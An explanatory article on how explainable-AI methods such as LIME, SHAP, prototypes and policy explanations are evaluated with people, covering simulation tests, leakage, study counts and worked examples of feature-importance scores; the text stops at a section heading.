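# Do Users Understand AI Explanations? Testing Feature-Importance, Prototype and Policy Explanations on People

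## Explanation methods and how rarely they are tested on people

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that generate information meant to help a person understand what an AI system does. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at just twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020.

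Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and the system turns an applicant down. The bank sends her a short list with the refusal: existing debt −0.40, income −0.15, eight years in the same job +0.10. A minus sign means the factor counted against her, and the further a number is from zero, the more the factor counted.

The bank gave the applicant an explanation. Whether it is accurate, so that debt really contributed more than income to the refusal, depends on how the bank computed the scores. Someone has to examine the system to check this, and the applicant can't help. She may also misunderstand the explanation. She may conclude that paying off half her debt would get her the loan, when the system would refuse her again, or she may take the numbers for percentages. To find out whether she understood it, someone has to ask her a question that has a right answer.

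A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drives the system's output, and an unfaithful explanation can still seem sensible. Nauta and colleagues describe experiments by Adebayo and others on pictures that highlight the parts of a photograph supposedly behind a system's decision. Some of those pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any image. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted will probably find it a sensible reason for the answer "bird", whether or not the system used the outline. Conversely, if a system has learned nonsense from bad data, a faithful explanation will be nonsensical, and people will tend to blame the explanation.

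### Classifiers, agents and three families of explanation

The bank's system is a model, which in machine learning means a function *f*, fitted to data by a computer, that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*). A model whose output is a category (grant or refuse, benign or malignant) is a classifier. A local explanation concerns one output *f*(*x*), while a global explanation concerns *f* as a whole. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a rejected loan application as an example of when a local explanation is needed. An astronomer who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation in general needs a global one.

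A reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of choices. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts it learns which actions bring more reward in the long run. In Pac-Man, the state is the maze with its pellets and ghosts, the actions are the directions of movement, and the reward is points. The rule the agent learns for picking an action in each state is called its policy.

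Agents are harder to explain than classifiers, for two reasons given in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021). First, an agent's actions are connected, so a useful explanation often has to cover several of them. For example, an agent in a game might go left, then up, then wait, all to avoid one ghost. Second, an agent usually learns by trial and error rather than from situations that people have labelled with the correct action, so an explanation has no human labels to draw on.

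Three families of explanation recur in the research on users.

*Feature importance*, also called attribution, gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. The applicant's list is an example. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or regions, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap, with colour laid over the picture. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation in the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed.

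*Prototypes* are stored examples, or parts of examples, that a model compares with a new input. A system that reads mammograms might explain a "malignant" result by showing a patch of the new scan next to the most similar patch from an earlier malignant case. Part of the method's appeal is that radiologists often reason from earlier cases too.

*Policy explanations* are meant to show how an agent acts or what it is trying to achieve. They can be rules, sentences, or video clips of the agent in revealing situations. Wells and Bednarz describe an early example, a 1994 system by Johnson that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. The system returned to the moment of a decision, changed the situation repeatedly, and recorded which changes led the agent to act differently.

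### End users, developers and domain experts

An end user is a person who uses a model's output or is affected by it, but did not build the model. The loan applicant and the clerk who tells the applicant about the refusal are both end users. The engineer who built the model is a developer. A domain expert knows the subject matter, such as lending or radiology, and may also be an end user, like a radiologist who reads scans with a model's help.

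The same explanation can help one of these people and fail another. An engineer can see from a table of scores that the model relies on the applicant's postcode, and then fix it. The applicant lacks that background and has a different question. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that domain experts may even prefer a somewhat larger and more sophisticated model, because it confirms facts they already know. Time also matters, since a doctor at a bedside has far less of it than a scientist with a dataset.

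A developer's good opinion of a method is poor evidence about end users. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a project. About three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Yet 44% said they had difficulty explaining results to end users, and the same share did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four people (12%) had run a user study. The sample is small and probably overrepresents people who like these methods.

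### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating an explanation method into three levels, and most later work uses their scheme.

The most demanding level is *application-grounded* evaluation, with real users on a real task. To test a method meant to help doctors diagnose patients, for example, a researcher has doctors use it for diagnosis and measures whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

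*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can replace scarce experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, a test known as forward simulation. This level suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation, or functional evaluation for short, involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on a property that stands in for quality, such as how few rules it contains or how much the model's output changes when the highest-scoring features are deleted. This is fast and inexpensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that type of explanation, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where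 an experiment would be unethical. Validation should normally come first because showing that one decision tree is smaller than another is evidence about understanding only if people have been shown to understand smaller trees better.

Nauta and colleagues collect objections to testing explanations on people. Such studies take time and money, online platforms often pay their workers badly, and results are seldom comparable between studies. Another objection is that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study may give low scores to the methods that track the model most closely. That is a problem for any study that asks people which explanation they like. It matters much less for prediction tasks, because an explanation that pleases people but misleads them will lead them to wrong predictions. The objection also doesn't justify claiming, without a test,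 that users understand a method, and Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that the evaluation should match the claim.

### How often researchers test on people

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of scientific publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also had a phrase in the title or abstract suggesting a test on people, and 16 of the 253 were off topic, such as reviews and philosophical arguments. Three people scored each paper and confirmed a human study of some kind in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254. The team had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

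The other 109 papers used the vocabulary of human testing but ran no test. Some declared their method explainable by design. Others compared its output with existing human labels or noted that the method was trained on human data. Many treated explainability as obvious because the explanation was short or in plain language. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a well-known 2017 complaint by Miller and colleagues that the field neglects human testing, yet five of those had no human evaluation.

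Still, 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Nobody opened the roughly 18,000 papers that the second search left out, yet all of them are counted as untested. That search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so "user study", the usual term in the field, would not have matched. Neither would "an evaluation with users", because the words are in the wrong order. The 18,254 papers also include scientific work that uses explanations to learn about nature, where testing on lay users would have little point.

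Other reviews confirm the undercount. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in healthcare alone. Suh and colleagues fairly point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise their figure only to 7%.

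Reviewers who read a smaller set of papers find higher rates of user testing. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review, 22% included a user study, and the share stayed near one in five over the years the reviewers could track. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. Domain experts took part in only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers.

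A newer count by Moshkovitz and colleagues covers 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% of the papers, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The drop from the earlier 22% doesn't establish a decline, because the two counts cover different conferences and a different mix of topics. Much of the recent work studies the internals of models and may never have been meant for end users. A language model also classified the papers in the newer count. The researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, so the error rate across all questions may be about as large as the share they were trying to measure. A reasonable guess is that between one in ten and one in five explainability papers at the leading AI conferences include a user study. Neither count includes venues for research on human-computer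 interaction, where user studies are more common.

Some of the human studies are also weak. Among Suh and colleagues' 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the explanation explainable. Others compared the new method with a rival explanation that contained grammatical errors or logical flaws.

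For reinforcement learning, the evidence is thinner. Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 papers, mostly from 2019 and mostly about video games, and named the lack of user studies as a main limitation. Suh and colleagues, citing that review, report that 17 of the 25 papers had no user testing. The other eight are a larger share than Nauta and colleagues found for the field at large, but with only 25 papers the difference means little. The area has grown since then, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, a review from 2024, covers 189 studies.

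Explanations often go untested even in medicine, where one would most expect careful testing because the end users are identifiable professionals and mistakes can be serious. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 and found no validation of the explanation in 178 (48%). Experts or users were the main source of validation in 104, and another 74 combined methods, most often expert feedback with a numerical measure. That is far more human involvement than at the machine-learning conferences, but the experts mostly judged whether the explanation agreed with a clinician's own reasoning. A radiologist may approve a heatmap that highlights the tumour even if the model relied on something else in the scan. Her approval doesn't show that she could predict the model's output for the next patient.

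## What it means to understand an explanation, and how prediction tests measure it

Two applicants get the same list of scores from the bank. One can repeat it from memory. The other has forgotten the numbers but knows that clearing her debt would get her the loan and that a small pay rise wouldn't. Most people would say the second applicant understands the bank's system better, because she can do more with what she learned.

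Researchers have no agreed definition of understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a study of what people require from systems that explain themselves, adopts an account by Speith and colleagues that fits this judgement. On their account, a person understands something if and only if they have one or more abilities connected with it. The abilities run from recognising what a piece of information means to designing the whole system. Four of them matter most for testing explanation methods. In the bank's case they would be:

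- predicting the system's output, for instance whether it would lend to the applicant's brother
- predicting the effect of a change, such as paying off half the debt
- spotting an error, such as a refusal that rests on a debt she has already repaid
- stating the rule that the system follows, at least roughly

A person can have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, a clerk may recognize that a refusal is absurd but be unable to predict what the system will do with the next application. A claim that users "understand" a system is therefore incomplete unless it names the ability. Each ability corresponds to a task with correct answers, so researchers can measure demonstrated understanding instead of relying on perceived understanding, which is a person's own report of how well they understand.

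Some philosophers would require more than this for understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) raises the objection that someone can replicate a process without understanding it, and cites the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who reads no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a rule book. A person can also understand something without being able to put it into words. These distinctions matter little to most users of explanations. If the applicant can reliably work out what would get her the loan, she has what she needs, whether or not a philosopher would say she fully understands. But the objection is a good reason not to treat any single ability as the whole of understanding.

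Understanding a model is also different from understanding the world it makes predictions about. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that measured understanding with numbers. Every measure concerned the correct answer for an input (will this applicant repay?), the model's output (will the system lend to her?) or the model's errors, which are the inputs where the two differ. A loan officer mainly wants the correct answer, while an applicant who plans to appeal needs to know about the output and the errors. If a test doesn't separate the correct answer from the model's output, people who only know a lot about lending will seem to understand the model.

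### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person sees an input *x* and predicts the model's output *f*(*x*). The score is the share of inputs on which the prediction matches the output, whether or not the output is right. If the bank's system would wrongly refuse a reliable borrower, the correct answer in the test is "refuse".

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input *x*, the output *f*(*x*) and an explanation of that output. The researcher then changes the input to *x*′, and the person predicts *f*(*x*′). *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the chatbot, even though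 the answer about dolphins was true.

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that people should edit the input until the model's output changed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the edits and asked people only to predict the output, because this is easier to do at scale. Most later studies follow Hase and Bansal.

People can often predict a model fairly well with no explanation at all, so a score means little by itself. The quantity of interest is the gain:

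gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If participants correctly predict 62% of outputs without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. A gain near zero means the explanations did not help people in this test, and a negative gain means the explanations misled them.

Both tests work best when the model has only a few possible outputs. A reader who knows that a chatbot includes the key event in its news summaries can predict which event the next summary will include, but not its wording. For reinforcement-learning agents, researchers can ask people to predict the next action, or they can use goal identification, in which people pick the goal that the developers trained the agent to pursue.

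### The argument from prediction to understanding

Researchers who use these tests rely on an argument that they seldom write out:

1. The ability to predict a model's outputs on new inputs is part of understanding the model.
2. People predicted the outputs more accurately with the explanation than without it.
3. Nothing could have produced this gain except what people learned about the model from the explanation.
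4. So the explanation gave people some understanding of the model.

The abilities account supports the claim that prediction is part of understanding, and the experiment measures the gain. The argument usually fails because something else could have produced that gain.

A participant who has to predict whether a model will label film reviews as positive or negative can give her own opinion of each review as the prediction. If the model is usually right, she will score well without learning anything about it. But she will be wrong whenever the model makes a mistake, and those cases matter most to someone who wants to challenge a decision or catch an error.

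People may also predict well with the wrong rule in mind. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people on artificial curves for which prior knowledge was useless. Of the 23 participants who predicted at least 80% of outputs correctly from fully accurate explanations, nine described a wrong rule. They may have known the right rule without being able to express it, just as most cyclists can't say how they keep their balance. Or they may have learned a habit that happened to work. Suppose someone believes that the bank's system refuses tenants, when it refuses people with large debts. She will predict well as long as most tenants in the test have large debts.

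A researcher can include inputs on which rival rules give different answers, such as a tenant with no debts, to tell whether a person knows the rule or has a habit that happens to work. Without such inputs, a good score shows only that the person can predict the model on cases like those in the test, not that they could state the rule. That's still worth knowing, and it may be enough for some users.

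### Guessing the true label

Suppose the film-review model is right on 85% of reviews. A participant who ignores the explanation and always gives the true label agrees with the model on exactly those reviews, so she scores 85%. Researchers can remove this advantage by balancing the test items by model correctness, so that the model is right on half and wrong on half. The same strategy then scores 50%, the same as guessing at random between two labels.

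One might think that subtracting the score without explanations already solves the problem, since this participant would score 85% both times and show no gain. It doesn't, because an explanation can help people with the task while teaching them nothing about the model. Say that participants who skim the reviews get the true label on 80% of them, and that highlighted words make them read more carefully, so that they now get 95%. If their slips are unrelated to the model's, they agree with the model when both are right or both are wrong:

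- before: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%
- after: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5%

The gain is 10.5 points, and all of it comes from better reading. On balanced items the same people would score 50% both times.

Counterfactual tests also need a balance between edits that change the model's output and edits that don't. Small edits often leave the output unchanged, so people can score well by always guessing that it stays the same. Hase and Bansal therefore chose their edits so that half of them changed the output.

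Even on balanced items, people can predict some of a model's errors without an explanation, because they can make the same mistakes. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, ran simulation tests with large language models (LLMs) in place of human participants. In one condition, the LLMs saw balanced items and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the model's behaviour, and still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Giving the true label every time would have earned them 0.5, so they must have matched the model on at least 40% of its errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same ambiguous texts probably misled both. Human readers misjudge sarcastic reviews too, so a human score above 50% on balanced items is not enough to show that an explanation helped. Researchers need both balanced items and a comparison with people who had no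 explanation.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the output that people have to predict. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation allowed leakage because participants see an explanation of the same output they are trying to predict. LIME, a popular feature-importance method, also displays the probability the model assigns to each label. A participant who sees a high probability next to "positive" can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for both explanation and testing.

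The obvious way to prevent leakage is to show explanations only before the test. Participants study some examples with explanations, then predict the outputs for new inputs without explanations. This makes the test harder, since people have to remember what they learned and apply it to unfamiliar cases. An alternative is to show an explanation during the test that doesn't reveal the answer. Baer and colleagues did this with heatmaps that marked the decisive stretch of each curve. Participants still had to look at the curve to see whether that stretch held a peak or a valley, and its position was random, so it gave no hint of the class. Counterfactual simulation is less prone to leakage because the explanation concerns the original input, whose output participants already know.

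Sometimes the leak is harder to notice. In another experiment, Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the LLMs could not use prior knowledge about, say, surgeons and dentists. They then added a dummy explanation that gave only the real class name. It outperformed every other explanation of its type. Once an LLM can match Class 0 to "surgeon", it can classify the texts itself without any information about how the model works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in any test with disguised labels, because if a real method scores no higher than the dummy, its score may come from leakage.

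Newer automated tests can carry the same risk. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces the user with a second model, which receives each test input together with its explanation. A trained model may pick up patterns in the explanations that hint at the output but that no human reader would notice.

### Five methods tested on students

Hase and Bansal say their experiment was the first to combine four safeguards. They kept explained examples separate from test items, compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, balanced the items by whether the model was correct, and required participants to predict every output. In an earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants could skip items, which favours explanations that give a clear answer for a few inputs and are useless for the rest.

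The experiment used text and tabular data. The text consisted of single sentences from film reviews, which a model labelled positive or negative with 81% accuracy. Each row of the tabular data listed facts about one person, such as age and education, from which a model predicted with 83% accuracy whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods. LIME lists the features that most influenced the output, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a simple condition, such as the presence of a certain word, that almost always keeps the output the same. Their Prototype method shows the most similar stored example, and the Decision Boundary method shows a series of edits to the input that ends with a different output. The Composite method combines all four.

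The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three, two for failing a screening test and one for finishing implausibly fast. Ten took part a second time with a different method and dataset, for a total of 39 test sessions and 2,166 responses. Each session covered one method and one kind of data.

For forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. For counterfactual simulation, students saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output.

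Without explanations, students predicted about 63% of outputs correctly on text and 71% on tabular data. The table shows the gains from explanations in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Each response counts under both its kind of data and its kind of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
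| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold, LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and prototypes in counterfactual tests (p = .032), are statistically significant. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and the usual threshold is .05. At that threshold, twenty comparisons would produce one significant result by chance on average. Two or more would occur about 26% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but that figure is only a rough guide because the same responses appear in both halves of the table. A common correction for multiple comparisons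 divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .0025 here, and both p-values are well above that.

The results also don't show that the other methods failed. Sixteen of the eighteen non-significant results are compatible with a gain of ten points, which would be well worth having. With about four sessions for each pairing of method and data, the experiment could detect only large effects, and Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide intervals. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found that 88% of 220 user studies published in this field from 2012 to 2022 gave no reason for their sample size.

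The four safeguards don't address another flaw in the design, which is that students always predicted first without explanations and then with them, on the same items. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could come from having a second attempt. A group that did everything twice without explanations would have shown how much. In the counterfactual tests, all five methods show a positive gain, as they would if second attempts helped a little regardless of method. The forward tests show no such general rise, even though students had a second look at the examples.

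Individual test items give some idea of why explanations helped or didn't. One counterfactual test changed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model labelled both positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a negative weight to "sucks", which the edit replaced with a similar word. A reader could work out from this that the label would stay the same. Students answered correctly in three of six responses before seeing LIME or prototype explanations, and in five of six afterwards.

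In another item, an edit changed a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events" to a "teary" one "vibrant with devoid events", and the label flipped to negative. Anchor's rule required the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the edit and couldn't help students predict the new label. LIME's weights were all tiny, so they gave no sign that these edits would matter. Only seven of 13 responses were correct. To predict a change, students needed to know which features were necessary for the output, but the explanations mostly listed features that had supported it.

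Hase and Bansal acknowledge that the clumsy wording of these edits is also a weakness, since reviewers don't normally write that way. They use the edits because a model will still produce an output for odd inputs, and users may want to know what it will be. In the forward tests, some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, so a low score may mean that the explanation was hard to remember, even if it was clear at the time.

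### What people already know about the task

People with different prior knowledge learn different things from the same explanation. Chen and colleagues turned this observation into a formal argument. They use "intuitions" to mean anything a person already knows or believes about the task, true or false, such as the belief that education raises income.

They imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic with a model's help. The explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with the label "sports", which will help it predict the model's outputs. But it can't tell whether the connection makes sense, so it learns nothing about which texts are really about sport or when the model is wrong.

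Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the model alone can improve a person's predictions of the model's outputs, even if the person has no intuitions about the task. They also prove that, for people who can already see the output, such an explanation cannot improve their grasp of the correct answer or of the model's errors unless they bring intuitions of their own. The explanation comes entirely from the model, and the proof assumes that the output is already the model's best guess. So once a person knows the input and the output, the explanation adds no information about the correct answer, and a person without intuitions about the task can do no better than follow the model.

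People can compare an explanation with their intuitions, and a wrong intuition can lead them to reject a correct output even when the explanation is accurate. If a model flags a hotel review as fake and the explanation highlights "Chicago", a reader may think that a city's name is irrelevant and suspect an error. But the word was a useful clue in the dataset that Chen and colleagues discuss. Paid writers had made up the fake reviews, all of hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or the neighbourhood.

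Given its assumptions, the second theorem is close to true by definition, and people who know nothing about a task are rare. The theorem also stops applying once an explanation includes facts about the model's record. Chen and colleagues suggest adding, for example, that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature, which even someone who knows nothing about the task could use. The theorem about predicting outputs describes what an ideal reasoner could learn, and real people often learn less. In the study by Baer and colleagues, intuitions could neither help nor mislead, yet fewer than half of the participants with fully accurate explanations (23 of 51) predicted at least 80% of the outputs. The argument's lasting practical lesson is that anyone who claims an explanation will help users catch errors should say which knowledge the users need for it and check that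 they have it.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up the model outputs and highlighted features that participants saw. For 106 participants, they labelled the features "A" and "B", so that intuitions were of little use. This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. But the size of that difference depends on the design. Half the outputs contradicted the idea that education raises income, so people who knew what the features meant had good reason to disagree about half the time.

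A more informative result comes from the 70 participants who held the intuitions that Chen and colleagues had assumed, that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. When the output matched a person's level of education, these participants agreed with it in 127 of 140 answers if the explanation highlighted education, and in 117 of 140 if it highlighted age. The outputs were the same, so the explanation must account for the difference of about 7 points (p = .017). When the output went against the level of education, agreement fell to 22–25%, whichever feature the explanation highlighted. Participants' own view of education therefore affected their agreement far more than the explanation did. Because participants could see the output, the experiment measures agreement and not the ability to predict the model, and Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't directly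 test their theorems.

In simulation tests, people's intuitions can obscure the effect being measured. A participant who already has a firm opinion about every film review has little reason to consult an explanation. Poché and colleagues found something similar with LLMs, which gave the true label for easy film reviews nearly every time, whatever explanation they received. Telling the LLMs to imitate the model generally lowered their scores. Explanations made the clearest difference when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". One response is to use material that means nothing to participants, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves. This isolates what the explanation contributes, but it doesn't show how people would do with loans or X-rays, about which they already have opinions.

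### Language models that explain themselves

Many recent simulation studies test the explanations that LLMs write about their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question, the answer of a "robot" (really an LLM) and a follow-up question, then predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up. The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own opinion. In a second phase, participants also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer. The human test covered 50 questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up. Other LLMs took a version of the test as judges.

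The explanations raised accuracy for people and for the LLM judges. The average gain was about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted more of the answers without help. The gain also depended on how Hong and Roth constructed the follow-up questions. When a question came with a relevant background fact, the stronger judge got 63% right with no explanation, so there was less left to gain. Each judge had to decide whether it could infer the answer at all, so part of the improvement may have come from explanations making the judges more likely to guess. Hase and Bansal ruled this out by requiring a prediction for every item.

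*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result, with only LLMs as test-takers. They had to predict how a model's behaviour would change in cases where it had done something unusual or made a mistake. Explanations from models without special training did not improve predictions across five test-takers of different strength. Models trained to explain themselves gave confident, specific accounts of what would have changed their behaviour, but many were wrong. These accounts helped the weaker test-takers and lowered the scores of the stronger ones. Strong test-takers probably predict much of the behaviour correctly without an explanation, so a confident but wrong explanation can mislead them on questions they would otherwise have got right.

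## Feature importance: what the scores say and what users take from them

The bank's list gave the applicant's existing debt a score of −0.40. The meaning of that score depends on the procedure that produced it. Two popular procedures, LIME and SHAP, are available as software libraries that anyone with a trained model can run in a few lines of code. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem, used an explanation method and called the result explainable or interpretable. Most used SHAP or LIME. In 152 of the 187 papers (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations, either by computation or with people.

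### How LIME computes its scores

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single input. LIME doesn't need to look inside the model, since it works entirely from inputs and outputs. For an input *x* with *n* features, the steps are:

1. Make many altered copies of *x* by hiding or changing some features at random. With a film review, this means deleting words.
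2. Run the model *f* on each copy *z* and record the output *f*(*z*).
3. Give each copy a weight π(*z*), which is larger the closer *z* is to *x*.
4. Fit a linear formula *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ to the outputs. Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The best fit is the one that makes the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies as small as possible.
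5. Report *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, or the largest few of them, as the scores.

If the word "funny" gets a score of 0.3, keeping it in the text raises the fitted formula's output by about 0.3. The real model may behave differently, especially if the effect of "funny" depends on the words around it. The score also depends on how quickly π(*z*) shrinks with distance, a setting that users rarely see.

### How SHAP computes its scores

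SHAP uses a method from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline, a reference input such as a typical applicant.

Let *N* be the set of all *n* features and *S* any group of them. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. The score of feature *i* is

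φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out feature *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The second bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the group. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* if the features are switched from baseline to actual value one at a time, in random order. So φᵢ is the average change in output when feature *i* switches, over all possible orders.

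The number of combinations of actual and baseline values doubles with each added feature and reaches 32,768 with 15 features, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample. Many applications average over a whole dataset instead of using a single baseline.

SHAP's scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

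### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a bank looks at only two features of an applicant, whether she has a steady job (*x*₁) and whether she has a clean payment record (*x*₂). Each feature is 1 if true and 0 if not. One possible model, "*x*₁ AND *x*₂", outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Another outputs their average, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | AND model | Averaging model |
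|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | ½ |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Take an applicant with both advantages, (1, 1), and the baseline (0, 0). With two features, both weights in the Shapley formula are ½, so the score of *x*₁ is:

- AND model: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- averaging model: ½ × (½ − 0) + ½ × (1 − ½) = ½

By symmetry, *x*₂ also gets ½ in both models. If the applicant lost her job, her output would fall to 0 in the AND model and to ½ in the averaging model. Her scores are the same in both models, so she can't tell from the scores alone which would happen.

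A refused applicant has the same problem. Suppose she has neither advantage, and the bank compares her with a baseline applicant who has both. Each feature gets −½ in both models. If she repairs her payment record, she moves halfway to approval under the averaging model but stays at 0 under the AND model.

LIME's scores sometimes differ between these two models. When LIME is fitted to all four inputs with equal weights, it gives each feature ½ in both models, just as SHAP does. If each hidden feature halves a copy's weight, the scores in the AND model rise to ⅔, while those in the averaging model stay at ½. If the distant input (0, 0) is left out of the fit, the scores in the AND model rise to 1, which is how much the output drops when one advantage disappears. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell which of these settings produced them.

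The applicant can get a direct answer to their question from a simpler method, Occlusion-1. It sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest alone and measures the change in output. The drawback is that the scores no longer add up. In the AND model, each feature gets a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is 1.

The totals can look even stranger in a realistic model. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, applied both methods to QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. For one fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has difficulty swallowing, QCancer estimates a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Occlusion-1 assigns 30.8 points to her difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to her indigestion. The six scores that participants saw add up to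 108 points, more than three times her total risk. The arithmetic is correct. Her risk is high because several factors occur together, so removing any one of them removes much of the risk.

When features interact like this, a method's scores generally can't both add up to the output and each give the effect of changing one feature. SHAP's scores add up, but users may well read them as the effects of single changes.

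### The impossibility theorems

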